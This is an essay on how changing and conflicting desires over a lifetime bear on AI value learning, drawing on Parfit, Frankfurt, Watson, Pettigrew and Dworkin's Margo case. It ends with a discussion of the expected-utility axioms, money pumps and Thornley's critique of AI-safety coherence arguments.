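Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, gave such choices to six people with amnesia and fourteen others of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Some choices involved losing money, and the delays ranged from a day to five years. Most people are less keen to put off a loss than to bring forward a gain, and a leading explanation is that they imagine the dread of waiting to pay. The people with amnesia, who have great difficulty imagining future events, showed a similar difference.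 They had answered the questions about gains ten to twenty-nine months before those about losses, so they are unlikely to have matched their answers from memory. Patt and colleagues suggest that general knowledge about oneself is enough to make such decisions.

With so few patients, though, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, of about one and a quarter standard deviations. The choices in this kind of test are also hypothetical, so people only read about the delay, whereas rats in animal studies have to live through it. The paper *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment* notes that animal studies, unlike those on people, have suggested a critical role for the hippocampus.

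Amnesia seems to interfere with acquiring new preferences. In one gambling game, players draw cards from several decks and gradually come to favour those that pay best in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with hippocampal damage never developed this preference, even when there was no pause between cards. They probably could not learn which decks were good, so the result does not show that they had stopped wanting to win.

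These cases are a problem for the view that direct memory makes someone the same person over time. On that view, K.C. has no link to the man who got on the motorcycle, and nobody next year will remember being K.C. today, yet he treats a payment due next year as worth waiting for. Psychological continuity theories fit these cases better, because they also count lasting beliefs, character and desires. But a normal discount rate is weak evidence that his desires lasted, because it compares him with other people rather than with himself before the accident. His tastes could have changed entirely while his patience stayed the same.

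### What makes relatives say that someone has gone

Relatives knew the patient before the illness, so they can make the comparison that is missing in K.C.'s case. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives how much the patient still seemed like the same person. The sample was 248 people, each with a family member who had one of three diseases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. Frontotemporal dementia often reduces empathy and changes social behaviour. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

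Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of symptom separately contributed to patients no longer seeming like themselves. Damage to moral traits contributed most, and frontotemporal dementia was the disease with the greatest effect. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the model accounted for the other symptoms. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, a study of people caring for a spouse with dementia, likewise found no correlation between memory problems and how continuous the relationship felt.

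It is harder to know what relatives mean when they say that someone is not the same person. A wife may say this of her husband and still visit him every day as her husband. *The moral self and moral duties* reports a related experiment on imaginary brain transplants and concedes that its design could not fully separate judgements of identity from judgements of similarity. For questions about desire, similarity may be what matters anyway. Empathy and honesty depend partly on what a person cares about, so the relatives seem to have been most troubled by changes in what the patient wanted for other people. They were much less troubled when a patient forgot the past but still cared about the same things.

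### Margo and her earlier wishes

As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not appear to remember people's names. He described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin then imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier asking doctors not to save her life if she developed dementia, and that she now needs treatment to survive.

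Dworkin thought the doctors should let Margo die. He rejected the idea that we respect people's choices because they know what is good for them, because people often make choices that are bad for them, such as smoking. He argued that we respect choices so that people can live by their own sense of what matters. Margo can no longer do this, and the document records the last time she did.

Dworkin's second argument concerned Margo's own good. We have experiential interests in things we enjoy, such as painting, and critical interests in what makes our life as a whole go well. Margo still has experiential interests but no longer has an opinion about her critical ones, so Dworkin held that her earlier opinion stands. On his view, keeping her alive would be bad for her even though she is enjoying herself.

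In a 1995 reply, Rebecca Dresser sided with the present patient. She argued that not everyone with dementia suffers from it, and that the state may have a legitimate interest in preserving a life like Margo's. She also pointed out that many people never write a directive, which is some reason to doubt that most of us care as much as Dworkin supposed about controlling how our lives end.

Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questioned whether Margo has lost as much as Dworkin assumed. A person may be unable to survey her whole life and still hold that some things matter. According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes such values from mere desires because the person thinks she is right to hold them, they affect her sense of her own worth, and she wants them realised whatever she will experience. A woman who could no longer plan a charity sale might still believe that she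 ought to help her neighbours, and be ashamed if she did not. Jaworska would count this as a capacity for autonomy, even if the woman needed other people's help to act on her convictions.

A follower of Dworkin can answer that dementia, like a hallucinogenic drug, produces values that are not really the person's own. Carter replies that people often abandon values that once seemed essential to them. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, but later gave up the idea without regret. The comparison is imperfect because Carter changed course after reflection, while Margo changed because of a disease, but it still casts doubt on Dworkin's assumption that a life should keep the same character throughout.

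*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* offers another challenge to the directive, arguing that it loses authority if the patient is only weakly connected to the woman who signed it. Parfit's degrees of connectedness would then determine how much an old wish counts. But relatives might disagree about the connection, since Strohminger and Nichols found that memory loss alone does not make a patient seem like someone else.

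Margo is a harder case for value learning than the man who loved the city at twenty-five and the countryside at fifty. A reward function that includes his age can favor each place at the right age. But Margo's earlier wish was for doctors not to treat her now, so both her wishes are about the same moment, and no score for treating her today can satisfy both.

It is also unclear whether Margo has a present wish to be treated. Firlik described her as contented but did not report that she asked to live longer. Carter infers a preference for treatment from her settled attitudes, whereas Dworkin would take her contentment as evidence only of what she enjoys. If a machine recorded Margo painting and smiling, its designer would have to decide beforehand whether that behaviour counts as choosing to go on living.

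## Arguments about which of a person's conflicting desires have authority

Margo's earlier wish and her present contentment belong to different stages of her life. Healthy people have conflicting desires too, sometimes at the same moment. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to quit. Whether a value learner should treat her lighting one as a mistake depends on which desire has authority. A desire has authority if satisfying it would give her what she really wants.

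### Desires about desires

In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Wanting heroin is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire. Frankfurt called the desire that moves someone to act their "will", and the wish for a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". A man curious about addiction may want to feel a craving for heroin but not want to act on it, in which case he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

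Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to win, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him (Frankfurt, quoted in Pomona College's course notes). Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. If the two addicts took the drug equally often, a learner that saw only this would infer the same reward function for both, even though, on Frankfurt's view, only the unwilling addict has taken sides against his craving.

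Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire should have authority merely because it is about another desire. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't settle it. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins either, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem again. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. He also pointed out that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. Someone thinking of leaving her job asks what is most worth doing, and she need not ask which of her desires she would like to act on.

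Watson proposed a different division, which he took from Plato, between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in what they desire. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say make a life good and defensible, when she is calm and not deceiving herself. She acts unfreely when something other than her values moves her and she cannot get what she values most.

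A learner could not find these values by excluding a person's appetites, since most people value meals partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if they lived on tasteless capsules instead. Sorting desires by their objects would not work either, because the same wish to eat may come from hunger or from a judgement about health. Watson admitted that the distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, which is the only evidence inverse reinforcement learning has.

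The learner could ask people what they value, but Watson gave two reasons to be careful with the answers. A craving can make someone think a drink is worth having, but only while the craving lasts. Upbringing can also leave a woman feeling that divorce is wicked when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson did not count feelings like hers as values, even though people express them in the language of values.

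Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a difficult case for this view. Huck sincerely believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. If asked in a calm moment, he might well condemn that sympathy. Most readers think the sympathy is the better part of him, so the desires a person endorses on reflection are not always the ones others should help her act on.

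### Bargaining without a ruling self

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, doubted that any part of a person has to be in charge. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he started from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's value rises steeply just before it arrives. A review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, uses the example of someone like the novelist Cheever, who plans in the morning to have a productive evening and then drinks in the afternoon. Suppose that a drink at 4 p.m. is worth 50 to him when he has it, that an evening's work is worth 100 at 8 p.m., and that he discounts both as follows:

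value now = value on arrival / (1 + 0.3 × hours of delay)

At 8 a.m., the drink is worth about 15 to him and the work about 22, so he plans to work. His ranking reverses at 3:20 p.m., and by 4 p.m. the drink is worth 50 and the work only 45, so he drinks. If he discounted exponentially, at the constant rate that IRL usually assumes, his ranking would never reverse.

Ainslie described the two sides as a long-range and a short-range interest, each of which survives because it sometimes gets its reward. The long-range interest cannot simply overrule the short-range one, but it can bring later rewards into the comparison. Suppose Cheever comes to see today's choice as a sign of what he will do tomorrow and the day after. At 4 p.m., he is then choosing between three drinks, worth about 59 in total, and three evenings of work, worth about 62, so he works. Ainslie compared this to bargaining in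 a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side cooperates only as long as it expects cooperation to continue. The bargain is fragile because Cheever can make exceptions. If today is his birthday, he can tell himself that drinking today doesn't predict what he will do tomorrow, and he is again choosing between one drink, worth 50, and one evening of work, worth 45.

This model explains how a person can keep a resolution without a ruling self, but not which of the two interests should prevail. Cheever prefers the work for most of the day, which seems to favour the long-range interest. But Ainslie thought that personal rules could become compulsions. A miser who cannot bring himself to spend money on a holiday has a strong, well-organised long-range interest, and he may be worse off for it.

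A designer might treat Cheever's afternoon preference as a failure to imagine the evening vividly enough. Parfit thought such explanations were often but not always right. He imagined a volunteer who pictures a pain and a pleasure as vividly as he can before he learns when each will happen. The volunteer will take a pill to forget his decision, so that neither dread nor anticipation can affect him. He might decline both experiences if the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year, but accept both if the order were reversed. Since he imagined them without knowing their dates, he could not have imagined the later one less vividly because it was later. Parfit was only predicting what the volunteer would do, but if he was right, some people would still prefer nearer rewards after thinking clearly, and a learner could not count this preference as a mistake without judging what is rational.

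### The Russian and his wife

Cheever's preferences change back by the next morning. In Parfit's best-known example of conflict over a longer period, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

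Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, she may ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. He told his wife in advance to ignore him, but he can still release her, just as a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order can still call off the attack. Parfit suggested that the wife could nevertheless consider herself bound if she thinks of the young man as an earlier self of her husband. She made her promise to that earlier self, who can no longer release her, just as a dead man cannot release someone from a promise to look after his children.

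Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argued that this reasoning defeats itself. If the two selves are different enough that the older man cannot release her, they are also different enough that the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Beck added that about twenty years would have changed the wife too, so she might no longer be bound by her promise or her marriage vows. And if her young husband is as good as dead, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent.

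Beck also made a more modest point that is harder to answer. The husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, character traits and projects, so he keeps some entitlement to release his wife from her promise, though she also keeps some obligation to refuse. Parfit's theory implies that both are matters of degree but gives no way to weigh them against each other. The young man's declaration that his ideals are essential to him does not settle which is stronger, because the older man could say the same about his new ideals.

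### What lost desires are worth

Parfit also asked whether a living person has any reason to satisfy desires that he no longer has. Some desires are conditional on your still having them later. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. But you might also meet a stranger on a train, hear about her ambitions, and strongly want her to succeed. You know that you will soon forget her, but you want her to succeed whether or not you still care when it happens.

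Suppose a man pays into a fund for fifty years to save Venice, and throughout that time wants Venice to be saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. On one theory of self-interest, he has most reason to do what will best fulfil all the desires he has over his whole life. He has only a few years left to live, so fifty years of strongly wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. The theory would then imply that it is irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

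A defender of the theory could say that the man may ignore a past desire if he lost it by changing his mind about what is worth wanting. But many desires fade without such a change of mind, as Parfit's own early wish to become a poet did. The defender could instead say that a desire's being past is enough reason to ignore it. Parfit thought this concession would damage the theory. If it can matter when someone has a desire, the defender needs a new explanation of why desires the man will have in ten years should count as much as those he has today.

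Thomas Nagel had defended this equal concern for the future in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that reasons are timeless, so someone who will need to speak Italian on a trip next month has a reason to learn it now, whether or not she wants to. Nagel saw that the case is harder when a person's values will change. He imagined someone who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. This person could treat all these values as preferences and keep "the paths to eventual respectability" open. Or he could be so sure that his later values are worthless that he refuses to provide for them.

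Parfit thought that the young man must give priority to the values he holds now, because nobody can give equal weight to what he thinks worthwhile and what he thinks contemptible. This is part of Parfit's present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what he wants or values at the time of acting. Parfit argued that you need not defer to your later self even if you expect to grow wiser, because if you can predict a particular change of mind and believe it will be an improvement, you have in effect already changed your mind. A sceptic may still ask why you are more likely to be right now than at sixty. But you could also ask why you are more likely to be right than other people, so this doubt is a reason to consider everyone's values, not just those of your past and future selves.

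Parfit's argument covers values and ideals but not simple tastes. A machine planning a house for a thirty-year-old could reasonably allow for the fact that she will probably want more quiet at sixty. But if she is a socialist who expects to become a conservative, she may not want the machine to prepare for that change. A reward function does not record whether a high score reflects a taste or a belief about what is good.

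### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes that he had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. He proposes that a person facing such a decision should treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group. To score an option, she multiplies each self's utility for it by a weight and adds up the results:

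score = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(future) × U(future)

The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, she averages the scores using her present estimates of how likely each outcome is. Pettigrew does not average beliefs across selves as he does values, because beliefs all aim at the truth about one world, whereas values have no common target, and because her current beliefs should already take account of her earlier ones. A member of a group could not complain if the person deciding used the best available evidence, but could complain if that person ignored everyone else's values.

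One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician. She has lost that wish completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Suppose that she can predict that she will value music a little more again later in life, and that her utilities are as follows:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
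|---|---|---|---|
| Join the band | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Study physics | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If Blandine gives her past, present and future selves a weight of one third each, the band scores 6.3 and physics scores 5, so she should join the band. If she weights them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, the band scores 4.6 and physics scores 6.5, so she should study physics.

The rule assumes that a utility of 10 for the past Blandine means as much as a utility of 10 for the present one. But multiplying all of one self's utilities by ten leaves its ranking of options and gambles unchanged. If Blandine does this to her past self's numbers and keeps the second set of weights, the band wins by 13.6 to 8.3. Pettigrew considers several ways to put the selves on a common scale. The simplest is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. In this example, it would treat the future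 Blandine, who barely prefers the band, as though she cared about the choice as much as the girl who dreamed of being a musician.

Even with a common scale, Blandine would need to choose how much weight to give each of her selves. Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable, though not rationally required, to give more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one. He also thinks that past selves deserve some weight when we now justly benefit from their sacrifices. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests these suggestions on Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. His present self is the closest to him, so he should make the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will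 prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to portraits, although her later values seem better.

Pettigrew could add a rule that gives more weight to morally better selves. But Burri points out that if the framework can fit whatever verdict someone finds reasonable, it offers little help to a person who does not yet know what to do. A value learner using the formula would have the same difficulty, because Blandine's choices at each age might show what she valued then but not how much weight her values at that age should get.

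### Choices that change the chooser

Blandine lost her interest in music without choosing to, but some decisions also change a person's values. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Deferring to her future self doesn't help, because she would later prefer whichever option she had rejected.

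L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raised a further problem about decisions of this kind. Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some of these also change what you care about. Paul's main example is having a first child, which she thinks often does both. Before you become a parent, you do not know what it would be like for you, so you cannot give it a utility. Afterwards you can, but your preferences will differ from those you had when you decided.

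One reply is that you can estimate your future values. You could look at how people like you felt after having children, give a probability to each way your values might change, and calculate as before. Paul objects that deciding this way lets statistics about other people replace your own point of view, and suggests that you consider instead whether you want to discover who you would become. This objection seems more serious for deciding whose satisfaction to aim at than for predicting satisfaction. A machine with records of a million parents might accurately predict that a woman would be glad to have had a child, even though she now has no wish to become someone who would be glad of it.

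The same difficulty affects Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. The test is whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Paul and Sunstein's concern that when a government nudges someone into a transformative choice, she may later approve of the nudge only because the choice changed her values. Her approval is then weak evidence that the nudge was justified.

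Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people often work towards new values gradually, rather than calculating whether to adopt them or choosing blindly. A student in a music appreciation class may be bored by symphonies but suspect that they contain something worth hearing. She knows that she only partly understands the value she hopes to acquire. For Callard, this partial understanding is enough for her to act rationally, because she can treat her present reasons as stand-ins for better ones that she will understand later. Her later self has some authority because it is the self she is trying to become.

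Pettigrew's Giang is in a similar position. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more, and he could probably learn to by spending time with his friend Gail. A learner that looked only at how he spends his evenings would recommend more serious films, while one that asked him about his aims might suggest seeing Gail. Callard's answer applies less well to people whose values change by accident, or to someone who becomes a parent without trying to learn what parents value. Aspiring to something also does not make it good, since a person can work patiently at becoming ruthless.

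In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster gave a reason to distrust some changes in preference even when the person is content with the result. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because they cannot have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. A woman whose country bars her from becoming a doctor may come to feel sincerely that she never wanted to be one. Her preference could be stable, fit with everything else she wants, and hold up however long she calmly reflects on it, so neither Frankfurt's test nor Watson's would detect a problem. Asking what she would want if she knew more, as some proposals for AI do, might not reveal the problem either, because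 she may not be missing any facts.

Elster's account suggests checking whether a lost desire returns when the constraint disappears. If a woman's interest in medicine returns once medical schools begin to admit women, their earlier exclusion of women probably explains why she lost it. If it does not return, she may never have been interested, or the adaptation may have become permanent. But adapting to circumstances is not always a distortion. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to love wheelchair basketball more than she ever loved running. A rule that discounted every preference that began with the loss of an option would discount hers, and she could reasonably object that she knows both sports better than the rule's author does.

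## What the axioms of coherent preference require

Pettigrew's formula for weighing Blandine's selves gives each self a utility function, so he assumes that she is coherent at every age, even though her values change over time. Decision theorists have worked out exactly what coherence requires, but they disagree about whether a rational person has to be coherent.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences over gambles, counting a certain outcome as a gamble with only one prize. They proved that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if, and only if, those preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms. In the usual notation, X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that she either prefers X or is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is more than 0 and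 less than 1. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the axioms in roughly this form:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
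| Continuity | If Y comes between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides leaves her ranking unchanged | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and p |

Transitivity rules out the cyclical preferences of the woman looking for a flat, who preferred cheap to central, central to quiet, and quiet to cheap. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

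Independence is harder to accept. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He takes the certain $2,400. He then chooses between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and this time goes for the larger prize. To fit his choice of the certain $2,400, a utility function u would have to satisfy:

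0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

A utility function that fits his other choice would have to satisfy the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both choices. The man might explain that a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing bothers him more when he could have had $2,400 for certain. Many people find this reasonable, although it conflicts with the independence axiom.

### What the theorem delivers

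If a woman does satisfy all four axioms, she ranks gambles by their expected utility, and her choices reveal the utilities. Suppose that she would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. A researcher offers her either Bangkok or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and the researcher gives Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The researcher could equally give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok would have 4. As with temperature scales, only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so any two utility functions for the same person satisfy:

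u′ = a × u + b, where a is positive

(In this example, a is 4 and b is 1.) The numbers do not show whether she would enjoy Cardiff more than her brother would, even if he accepts the same gambles. She might love it, while he might only dislike it less than his other options. For the same reason, Pettigrew needed an extra rule to put the past and present Blandine on a common scale.

The theorem does not imply that people do or should satisfy the axioms. Whether they do is a question for experiments. The theorem also concerns preferences at a single time, so a person whose utility function changed every day could still satisfy all four axioms each day.

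### Losing money on a cycle

The best-known argument that people ought to satisfy the axioms is the money pump. Suppose the woman with the cyclical preferences rents the cheap flat and would pay $1 to exchange any flat for one she prefers. A landlord who owns all three flats moves her from the cheap one to the quiet one for $1, from the quiet one to the central one for another $1, and from the central one back to the cheap one for a third. She is back where she started and $3 poorer, and she loses another $3 each time she repeats the cycle.

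A person can have such a cycle of preferences without being confused. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the higher rank pays only a little less. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays a lot more.

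This simple pump needs several assumptions. The woman's preferences must stay the same while she trades, and she must be willing to pay something to satisfy each one. She must care only about which flat and how much money she ends up with. She must also be willing to keep trading, and she must judge each swap as if it were the only one she would ever make, which decision theorists call myopic choice.

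The assumption that her preferences stay the same matters because people can also lose money by changing their minds. The man who loved the city at twenty-five and the countryside at fifty might pay to exchange a cottage for a city flat, and pay again to exchange it back twenty-five years later. He would have the cottage again and have paid two fees, though his preferences were never incoherent. A learner given a record of the payments without their dates could not determine whether his preferences were incoherent or had changed.

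Myopic choice is the easiest assumption to reject. Suppose the woman knows about all three swaps in advance, and the landlord will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she moved from the quiet flat to the central one, she would then pay to return to the cheap one, ending up where she started with $3 less. So she stays in the quiet flat. She has paid $1 for a flat she prefers to the cheap one, and the money pump has failed.

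*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump meant to work against people who reason in this way. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the landlord first offers to let the woman keep the cheap flat, with no further offers, if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he offers to swap the cheap flat for the central one at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap the cheap flat for the quiet one, also at no charge.

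She knows that she would accept the quiet flat if he offered it. So if he offered the central flat, she would be choosing between it and the quiet one, and would take the central one. But she would rather pay $1 and keep the cheap flat than end up in the central one. So she pays, although she could have kept the cheap flat for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds more offers to extend the argument to someone who pays over $1,000,000.

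This pump also avoids a weakness of earlier ones, which assumed that a person would keep trusting her own judgement after choosing irrationally. Here the rational choice is to pay immediately, which ends the trading.

A critic might object that the woman could mind paying for something she could have had for free, which would make keeping the flat after paying the landlord a different outcome from simply keeping it. Gustafsson replies that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, every possible series of choices counts as coherent. The designer of a value learner has the same problem, because how much history the description of a state includes determines which choices look contradictory.

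The woman could also decide in advance to refuse every offer and keep to her plan. Gustafsson rejects this defence because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still available. On this view, if the landlord offers the quiet flat, she should accept it, whatever she planned. This seems too strict as a description of people. Cheever kept his resolution to work in the evenings only because he saw each evening as part of a series.

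Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that even a successful argument against cycles would not establish all of transitivity. Suppose a man cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in his coffee, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If he cares only about taste, he is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so he violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin describes Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to cover such cases by replacing the original options with gambles.

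### Options that a person cannot compare

Completeness is open to doubt if a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, which is how most philosophers and decision theorists regard it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may not have reached any judgement about which of two options is better. It is not clear, for instance, that everyone should be able to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Completeness looks more obvious if preferring an option simply means choosing it, because a person who has to choose will then always reveal some preference.

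Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still has no preference even with the dollar, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

This test assumes that her preferences are transitive. She could be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the egg with a dollar and the album, while preferring the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Then her preferences would be complete but not transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when tests like this one reveal incompleteness. They conclude that such results need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

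Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people whose preferences don't rank every pair of options. A utility function can still agree with every preference such a person has, but many different functions will fit. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, described real life inaccurately, but that unlike them it was also hard to accept as an ideal. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964), a correction with the same title, gave conditions under which it holds.

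Suppose that the woman would take the egg if someone added $500 to it, and the album if someone added $300 to the album instead, but that smaller sums leave her undecided. If every dollar is worth the same to her, a utility function can value the album at anything from $300 less than the egg to $500 more and still fit her choices. A Bradley-Terry model would give the album a single score somewhere in this range. If she chose each item half the time, the model would score them equally, as if she were indifferent. Christiano's contractors could at least say that two video clips were impossible to compare.

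Preferential gaps can also cost people money. The woman might trade the egg for the album, since she does not prefer the egg, and then trade the album and a dollar for the egg, since she does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. She would end up with the same egg and a dollar less, though her preferences did not require her to make either trade.

Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that he thinks would force her to pay. A dealer offers to leave her alone with her egg for $1. If she refuses, he will ask for $2 instead. If she refuses again, he will offer her the album in exchange for the egg, and if she turns that down, he will offer the same exchange for a fee of $1. She can keep the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

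Gustafsson argues that she should avoid any step that might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything she prefers. If she turned down the free album, she might end up paying $1 for it, so she should accept it if the dealer offers it. If she refused to pay $1 at the start, she would risk paying $2 or ending up with the album. Paying $2 is worse than paying $1, and she does not prefer the album to the egg minus $1, so she should pay the $1.

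Thornley answers that she can avoid all such losses by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After refusing to pay $1 to keep the egg, she will not pay $2, and after refusing the free album, she will not pay for it. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, this policy never requires her to act against a preference.

Gustafsson would reply that the options an agent has turned down are sunk costs and should not affect what she does next. This is good advice for someone whose past spending tempts her to act against her present preferences. It is less convincing when she has no preference between the remaining options, because she has to choose somehow and loses nothing by taking into account what she refused.

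Thornley mainly addresses an argument by some AI safety researchers that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. They claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this.

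Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. A similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives both a person's utilities and her beliefs about probabilities from her preferences, does not mention them either. "Dutch book" arguments show how someone can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict her degrees of belief rather than her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

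Money-pump arguments are not theorems either, because they depend on disputable assumptions about how people should choose. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they do not apply to the woman with the egg and the album. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and sets out to prove that it is false in general. Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, but this objection does not show that incomplete preferences must lead to losses.

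### Which way to become coherent

The woman with the cyclical preferences may accept that she is incoherent but see no reason to change. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely she is to meet such a landlord. He does not claim that changing would be useful. If she only wants to protect her money, she could refuse to deal with the landlord.

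Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has questioned whether even someone who loses money has a reason to become coherent. The woman's $3 loss is bad by her own standards, but she paid it for three moves that she considered improvements. Grace asks why the loss should count against the woman's preferences when the improvements do not count in their favour.

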